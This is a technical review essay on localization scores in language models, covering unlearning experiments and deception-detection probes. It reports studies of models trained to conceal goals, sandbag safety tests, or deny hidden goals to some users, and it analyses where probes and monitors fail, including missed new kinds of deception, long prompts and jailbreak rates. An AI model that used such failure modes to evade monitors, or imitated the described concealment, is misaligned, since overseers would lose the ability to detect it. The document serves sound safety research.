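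Unlike the other methods, OracleGrad is given the true location, but it also uses a different training objective from SimNPO and changes only 15 per cent of the eligible weights. *LACUNA* doesn't include the obvious control, which is to run OracleGrad on a random 15 per cent. Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control, and the right location made no difference. So the true location may explain OracleGrad's advantage, but changing fewer weights could explain part of it too.

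In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the place that stores a fact is also the better place to edit it. They planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Their localization score identified the right place with an AUC of 0.98, but editing the place that stored the fact worked better for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, regardless of where the fact was stored. Similarly, some layers of GPT-J were better to edit than others, regardless of where tracing located the fact.

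Qian and colleagues therefore rank groups of weights by what the planned edit would do to them:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (predicted change in unrelated behaviour + a small constant).

A test on facts about fictitious authors used this ranking together with a step that can revise the selection during training. The combined method beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. However, on a scale of forgetting minus damage, it beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007 under the two unlearning objectives tested. Selecting weights by where the facts seemed to be stored scored 0.03 and 0.16 below the combined method, which is worse than random selection. The best weights also depend on the unlearning objective. The selections for the two objectives shared only about 14 per cent of their combined weights.

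### When the location did matter

The best evidence that location matters comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact. In the lookup stage, when a model processes an athlete's name, some MLP layers add information about the athlete, including their sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the answer, so Guo and colleagues suspected that it favours the extraction stage. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose most steeply.

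They then changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After each edit, they retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten sports when they had used causal tracing to choose which components to edit, but only about 20 per cent when they had edited the lookup layers. Edits to the lookup layers also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere.

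Probes help explain the difference. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. The edits had changed the model's answers but left the knowledge in place. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this explanation. It located vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them, whereas directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge.

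The retraining result comes from only one of the tasks that Guo and colleagues tried. On the others, relearning was too easy or too hard to reveal differences between locations. But they compared the lookup layers with random components, all MLP layers and the whole model, so their result doesn't just show that editing fewer weights is safer.

At first sight this contradicts the experiment with planted value vectors, but the two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement:

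- **What they measured.** Lee and colleagues mainly compared forgetting and retention during unlearning, without a retraining attack. An edit that hides a fact can look as good on such a test as one that removes it.
- **What they compared.** The lookup layers do a different job from the extraction components. Both regions in the planted experiment were random samples of value vectors from the whole model, so they contained much the same mixture of stages.
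- **Where the retained knowledge was.** Lee and colleagues let every weight change when they taught the model what it should retain. The region with the target facts therefore held about as much retained knowledge as any other region of the same size, and limiting an edit to it offered no special protection.

The third difference may matter most for localization scores, because they don't measure what else a unit does. In *LACUNA*, the people to forget and the people to remember had separate weights, so editing the right weights could protect the people to remember.

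### Two concepts with the same Gini index

Entanglement, the sharing of units with other abilities, can make removing one concept damage those abilities much more than removing another with the same score. Suppose a network has 100 units, three concepts that someone might want to remove, and a general ability that should be kept. Each concept is spread evenly over the units that carry it. Deleting a unit removes its part of both the concept and the ability.

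| | Concept X | Concept Y | Concept Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that carry the concept | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Gini index | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Theil index | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Part of the general ability in those units | 1% | 30% | 2% |
| Units to delete to remove 80% of the concept | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| General ability lost | 0.8% | 24% | 1.6% |

X and Y have the same profile apart from the labels, so every localization score that satisfies anonymity gives them the same value. Their removal curves are also identical, but removing Y does 30 times as much damage as removing X because Y's units also carry much of the network's general ability. Z is far less localized than Y, but removing it does much less damage.

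Dividing the units' share of the general ability by the share expected by chance would show the difference. Ten units chosen at random would carry about 10 per cent of the ability on average, so the ratio is about 0.1 for X and 3 for Y. Researchers can calculate this ratio whenever they have measured the same units' effects on both the concept and the ability.

A clean edit can be possible even when two skills share a unit. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts one circuit for the knowledge to forget and another for the abilities to retain, then writes both as logical formulas. Suppose a dangerous skill works if either neuron A or neuron B works, while a harmless skill needs both B and C. Removing the dangerous skill means changing both A and B, but the harmless skill needs B, so B is a "conflict neuron". If the dangerous skill instead needed both A and B, changing A alone would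 remove it without altering B, which both skills use.

*CLUE* uses a logic solver to sort a model's neurons in this way. It trains the conflict neurons both to forget and to retain, and trains the neurons that can safely change on forgetting alone. The paper reports better forgetting and better retention than earlier localization methods on tasks that include hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks. A localization score for the dangerous skill alone couldn't have identified the conflict neurons, because finding them requires a second circuit.

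### Varying entanglement on purpose

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested whether entanglement increases the collateral damage from unlearning. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and varied how separate biology was from everything else.

To do this, they used selective gradient masking, the technique behind the models with reserved neurons and heads described at the start. During training, the gradient determines how each weight changes in response to an example. Masking sets part of the gradient to zero, so the corresponding weights don't learn from that example. In every layer, Wybitul and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then treated the training text in three ways:

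| Text | What the model does with it | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | Processes the text normally | Only the reserved weights |
| A random 10% of other text | Processes it with the reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| The remaining 90% of other text | Processes the text normally | All weights |

The first rule steers knowledge of biology into the reserved weights. The second makes the rest of the model learn to work without them.

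One model was trained normally. The others used selective gradient masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. To check the result, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 passages per topic and measured the distance between topics in three ways. On all three measures, biology moved further from the other topics as masking increased, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent.

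They then used three standard methods to make each model forget biology, without telling the methods about the reserved weights. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4:

| Method | How it works | Damage in the most disentangled models, compared with the normally trained one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less likely while training on other text | About 4 times lower |
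| Weight divergence regularization | Moves the weights away from their original values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text in random directions and keeps others as they were | About 4 times lower |

The result for weight divergence is weak because the error ranges overlap. RMU did little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20 per cent masking, though still quite entangled, did about as well as the most disentangled ones. But the results for all three methods go in the same direction, and the researchers changed only the models, keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

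Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. Localization is the property most likely to have changed with it, because selective gradient masking was designed to concentrate a topic in a few weights. The models that forgot biology most cleanly were probably also those in which it was most localized, so the experiment can't separate the effects of entanglement and localization. Entanglement seems the more likely cause because, in the experiment with planted value vectors, the target knowledge was highly localized but the retained knowledge was everywhere, and knowing the target's location didn't help.

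Their measure of entanglement also differs from the one in the table of concepts X, Y and Z. It compares the final-layer activations that different topics produce instead of counting shared units. Two topics could produce very different final-layer activations while using many of the same neurons in earlier layers.

### Removing deception ten times

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small language model with 82 million parameters. Deception here means giving a factually wrong answer when the prompt asks for a false statement. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on two MLP layers, ranked their features by how strongly they responded to false statements, and removed up to 50 of the top ones. He then retrained the model on false statements for five epochs and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

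After each removal, the score for deception dropped sharply. Retraining always brought it back, often above its starting level. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, meaning its predictions got worse. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and entangled with general language ability.

Kapelko acknowledges as a limitation that the experiment has no control run that removes random features. Without one, we can't tell whether removing deception features did more damage than removing 50 random features would have. Perplexity rose mostly during retraining, so repeated training on a small set of false statements could have caused much of the damage by itself. Running the same retraining without removing any features would be a useful second control.

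The ranking of features is also a problem because it divides a feature's highest activation on false statements by its average activation on true ones. A feature that responds rarely but strongly gets a high score even if it responds the same way to true and false statements. Some of the removed features may therefore have had little to do with deception.

Recovery after retraining is also weak evidence that a concept was distributed. Retraining the model on false statements teaches it the skill again, and it could relearn even a perfectly localized skill in other units. Self-repair is different because it happens without training. The retraining test for athletes' sports is more informative because the model was retrained on half of the forgotten facts and tested on the other half.

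### Testing the scores themselves

These experiments mostly compare places to edit within a model. They don't compute a Gini index, entropy or Theil index for many concepts and check whether the score predicts how hard each concept is to edit. The analysis of the 74 concentrated facts in GPT-J comes closest, but it tested whether tracing identified the best layer to edit for each fact.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take about fifty concepts in one model, compute several localization scores for each, and then use the same method to remove each concept until, say, 80 per cent of it was gone. They would measure the damage to other abilities before and after a retraining attack. Fifty concepts would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 between a score and the damage about four times out of five. The analysis should also include the overlap between each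 concept's units and those of the abilities to retain, to check whether the localization score predicts anything that the overlap doesn't.

I expect the effective number of units to predict how many units an edit has to change, at least when the edit deletes units. I am much less sure whether any of the scores predicts the damage an edit does, because editing two concepts with identical profiles can do very different amounts of damage.

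## What localization scores say about monitoring

A probe needs only one place where it can read a concept reliably, whereas editing the concept requires accounting for every unit that carries it. If each of a network's 50 layers holds an equally clear copy of the concept, the Gini index over layers is 0, the value for a fully distributed concept, but a probe on any single layer could still read the concept reliably.

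An index of 0 doesn't guarantee this, because each layer could instead hold an equally faint trace. To compare the two cases, define a probe's separation as the gap between its average scores on deceptive and honest text, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores are Gaussian, then

AUC = Φ(separation / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

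| Network with 50 layers | Gini of the separations | AUC, typical layer | AUC, best layer | AUC, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of 3 in every layer, identical errors | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Separation of 0.42 in every layer, independent errors | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Separation of 3 in one layer, 0 in the rest | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two networks have the same index, but a one-layer probe works in the first and not the second. If researchers find the right layer, the probe works just as well in the third network, which has the highest index possible with 50 layers.

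Clear copies of a concept are plausible in a transformer because of the residual stream. If layer 20 writes a concept into the stream and later layers don't change it, probes can read it at every layer from 20 to 50. In this example, the Gini index is 0.98 for what each layer writes but only 0.38 for what a probe can read at each layer.

### Summaries that suit probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) measured how well linear probes can separate classes at each layer. Probe accuracies don't add up to a total, as the earlier example of ten deception probes showed, so other summaries suit them better.

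The simplest localization score is the accuracy of the best single unit. Researchers should choose that unit on one set of examples and test it on another, because the best of 50 useless units, each tested on 100 examples, would reach about 61 per cent by luck.

A curve of accuracy against the number of units read is more informative. Suppose n layers have equal separation and the correlation between any two layers' errors is ρ. Averaging their scores multiplies the separation by

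√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With six layers, the factor is 2.4 if the errors are independent, 1.3 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.04 if ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 0.9, adding more layers cannot raise the factor above 1.06.

Agreement between the units is therefore also worth reporting. Researchers should measure it separately for deceptive and honest texts, since two accurate probes will agree across the whole dataset just because both are right.

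The same formula helps in choosing between sparse probes, which read a few neurons or features, and dense probes, which read all of them. If many neurons carry the same information with the same errors, a sparse probe performs almost as well as a dense one. This was roughly true of the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues re-examined, most of which closely matched neurons the classifier had dropped. A sparse probe's success therefore shows that a few neurons are enough to read a concept, though hundreds may carry it.

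### Deception probes by size and depth

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on four Qwen 2.5 models and two DeepSeek-distilled reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, then trained a classifier on the activations at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

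Probe accuracy was close to chance in the models with 1.5 billion parameters. It reached 70 to 80 per cent in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and over 90 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Probes on early layers did little better than guessing. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and fell only slightly after that, so anyone building a monitor would have several good layers to choose from.

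Part of the trend with size may come from differences in the arguments. When asked for a deceptive argument, the smallest Qwen model produced one 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent for the largest. The researchers filtered out the failures, but the remaining arguments from small models may still have been less clearly deceptive. They also acknowledge that explicitly asking for a wrong argument may not capture true deception.

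They then counted the directions in activation space that encode deception and found about 20 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in both the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### A hundred directions or one

The count comes from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word representations. For a yes/no concept, it works like this:

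1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. The classifier has a weight vector, w.
2. Remove every activation's component along w by replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). What remains lies in the nullspace of w, the set of vectors perpendicular to it, so this classifier can no longer tell the activations apart.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains. It has to use a direction perpendicular to w.
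4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class.

Each round removes one direction, so the number of rounds is the number of directions.

INLP can count several directions even when the concept occupies one. Suppose neuron A's activation is z + t and neuron B's is t, where z is 1 for deceptive text and 0 for honest text, and t is something unrelated, such as formality. The best classifier subtracts B from A to get z. Removing that direction changes both activations to t + z/2, which is still higher on average for deceptive text, so a second classifier can use it. Removing the second direction leaves nothing, so INLP has counted two directions and also removed the information about formality.

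A better choice of direction avoids this. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removes the difference between the two classes' average activations. In the example, the averages differ only in neuron A, so this deletes A and leaves B, which contains only t. To remove gender from word embeddings, this method needed one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15. With random projections added after the first, its other effects on the embeddings matched those of INLP. This suggests that INLP's later rounds do much the same as deleting random directions.

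*LEACE* (2023) proves that one direction is enough. For the usual convex losses, such as logistic loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class can't be lower than its loss at the class's average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, the classifier therefore can't beat one that always gives the same answer. Conversely, if no linear classifier can do better than that, the averages must be equal.

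LEACE, the method named in the title, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. It first rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes the direction in which the classes differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept and an invertible covariance matrix, this amounts to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix. The fraction estimates how much of the concept x contains, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. In the two-neuron example, LEACE turns A into t plus a constant and leaves B alone, so t survives in both neurons.

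INLP therefore finds nearly a hundred directions for deception in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while LEACE finds one. LEACE finds only one because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for any binary concept, and none if the averages are already equal. It would give the same count for refusal, or for whether a text mentions a dog.

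The count of nearly a hundred measures how many times researchers can remove a classifier's direction and still train another one that works. It depends on the model, the type of classifier, the amount of training data and the accuracy at which researchers stop. It doesn't measure how many directions the model uses, and the directions needn't be separate representations of deception. A count of a hundred also doesn't necessarily mean the concept is distributed, because if a hundred of the model's 5,120 dimensions shared it equally, the Gini index would still be 0.98.

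The gap between the methods is wider for concepts with more classes. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

Neither method makes a concept completely unreadable. After 35 rounds of INLP, the accuracy of a linear classifier for gender fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85 per cent. Even a linear score can remain useful when both groups have the same average. Suppose honest texts always score 0, while 90 per cent of deceptive texts score 1 and the rest score −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression would learn nothing from the score, but an alarm set at 0.5 would catch 90 per cent of the deceptive texts with no false alarms.

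These methods also show that a concept may be easiest to read in one part of a network but affect the output most in another. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read it best in earlier layers. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could flag likely false answers before the model wrote them, but steering the activations did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested.

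### Probes that read several layers

The choice of layer hardly matters for some probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer, the training facts, the tokens read and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The layer explained 2.7 per cent of the variance in AUC, while the instructions explained 70.6 per cent. The results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were similar, at 5.8 and 71.0 per cent.

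This is compatible with the strong effect of depth that Boxo and colleagues found, because Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, none of which is early. Within the range where probes work, the exact layer may matter little.

Combining layers can still help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the probe used every layer, about 1.4 per cent of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded, and every version that used fewer layers did worse.

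This doesn't show that the concept is spread evenly over the layers. Additional layers could contain different information about harm, or the same information with different errors, and the extra weights also make the probe more flexible. Checking how correlated the layers' errors are would help tell these explanations apart.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four ways of combining the six layers that their deception probes read. The simplest trains a separate linear probe on each layer at the final token and averages the scores. The most complex, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. In a test where AI agents carried out hidden tasks, the four designs were within 0.05 AUC of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, the axial probe reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. The axial probe also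 reads more tokens, so the way it combines layers may not explain the whole difference.

### New kinds of deception

Much of this work builds on a probe for strategic deception that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a model simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear classifier on the activations to predict which instruction the model had received. They left the end of each statement out of the training so that the probe would detect an intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true.

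According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe generalized surprisingly well to a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests, with AUCs above 0.96. It also flagged some honest responses. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate in the replication to 73.2 per cent. This kind of error wouldn't affect an AUC, because an AUC doesn't use a threshold.

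Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe of the same design on ten deception datasets. Its AUC was highest (0.984) on a dataset where the model was told to lie and lowest (0.374, worse than guessing) on one where it lied under pressure. Yet probes trained on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of those probes may have learned quirks of their dataset, but the deceptive and honest responses were clearly distinguishable in the activations. The original probe used a direction that didn't work for the new kind of deception.

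Researchers cannot use a localization score for the training examples to predict whether a probe trained on one kind of deception will miss another. Each kind could occupy a single direction in the same layer, with a Gini index close to 1, but if the two directions were perpendicular, a probe for one would miss the other. Researchers could better predict this failure by measuring the angle between the directions or testing the probe on the other kind.

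Training the probe on a more suitable pair of instructions, about lying under pressure, raised its AUC on the hardest dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after the fact raised the average AUC over all ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe reached only 0.721. Some of the sixteen kinds of deception tested overlapped. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85.

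Lies that a model learns in training can be harder to detect than lies it tells on request. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to make sure they held the belief. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on the trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the alarm threshold.

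Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven models from that project and one of their own, with probes trained on a far larger and more varied set of falsehoods. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for the one that pretended to be bad at mathematics. However, the models' probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether they had been truthful gave a similar median AUC, so reading the activations added little in this test.

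The researchers' own model secretly steered business customers towards a particular company but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies, but it flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may "believe" the denial when talking to free users. If so, the probe was working correctly, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

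### Concentration over tokens

Localization matters more for monitoring when it is measured across the tokens of a conversation. Suppose a prompt contains ten harmful tokens, and a probe scores each of them 1 and every other token 0. The average score is 0.1 in a 100-token prompt but 0.0001 in a 100,000-token prompt, while the Gini index over tokens rises from 0.90 to 0.9999. A probe that relies on the average would almost certainly miss the attack in the longer prompt.

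Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They improved the results by taking the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions instead of averaging over tokens. Relying on a single token risks false positives, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a stray high score. Another of their designs therefore averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Cunningham and colleagues similarly average over 16 tokens during training.

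Both groups use the probe as a first filter and send uncertain or suspicious cases to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the language model, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. Human attackers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. Adding the probe helped partly because its predictions correlated less with the language model's than two language models' predictions did with each other. This correlation is easy to measure, but a localization score contains no information about it.

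### Cost, accuracy and robustness

A high localization score over layers suggests that a probe may need to read only one layer, but this saves very little computation when the monitor is running. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's activation, a linear probe takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token on one layer and about 377,000 on all 46. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. Reading fewer layers could matter more when training the probe, because researchers may have to store the activations of many long conversations.

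The localization score is also a poor guide to accuracy. Ermellino and colleagues' probes each used a single direction, so they were all equally localized. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, were above 0.90 for finance, regulation and law with the better models, but only reached the low to mid 0.70s for subtle hate speech. A low localization score across layers is no better a guide to accuracy, because it can result from either clear copies of the concept or faint traces of it.

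If a network has copies of a concept in several layers, a monitor that reads more than one of those layers could be more robust to later training that damages one copy. The copies offer less protection if they all change together or if the probe's direction doesn't work for a new kind of deception. A model may also change the representation that a probe reads, whatever the concept's localization score was beforehand.

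Retraining the probe can take little data, at least after ordinary fine-tuning. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector for breaches of regulations on nine models that had been trained further. Refitting it with ten new pairs of examples kept its AUC within 0.007 of its AUC on the original model.
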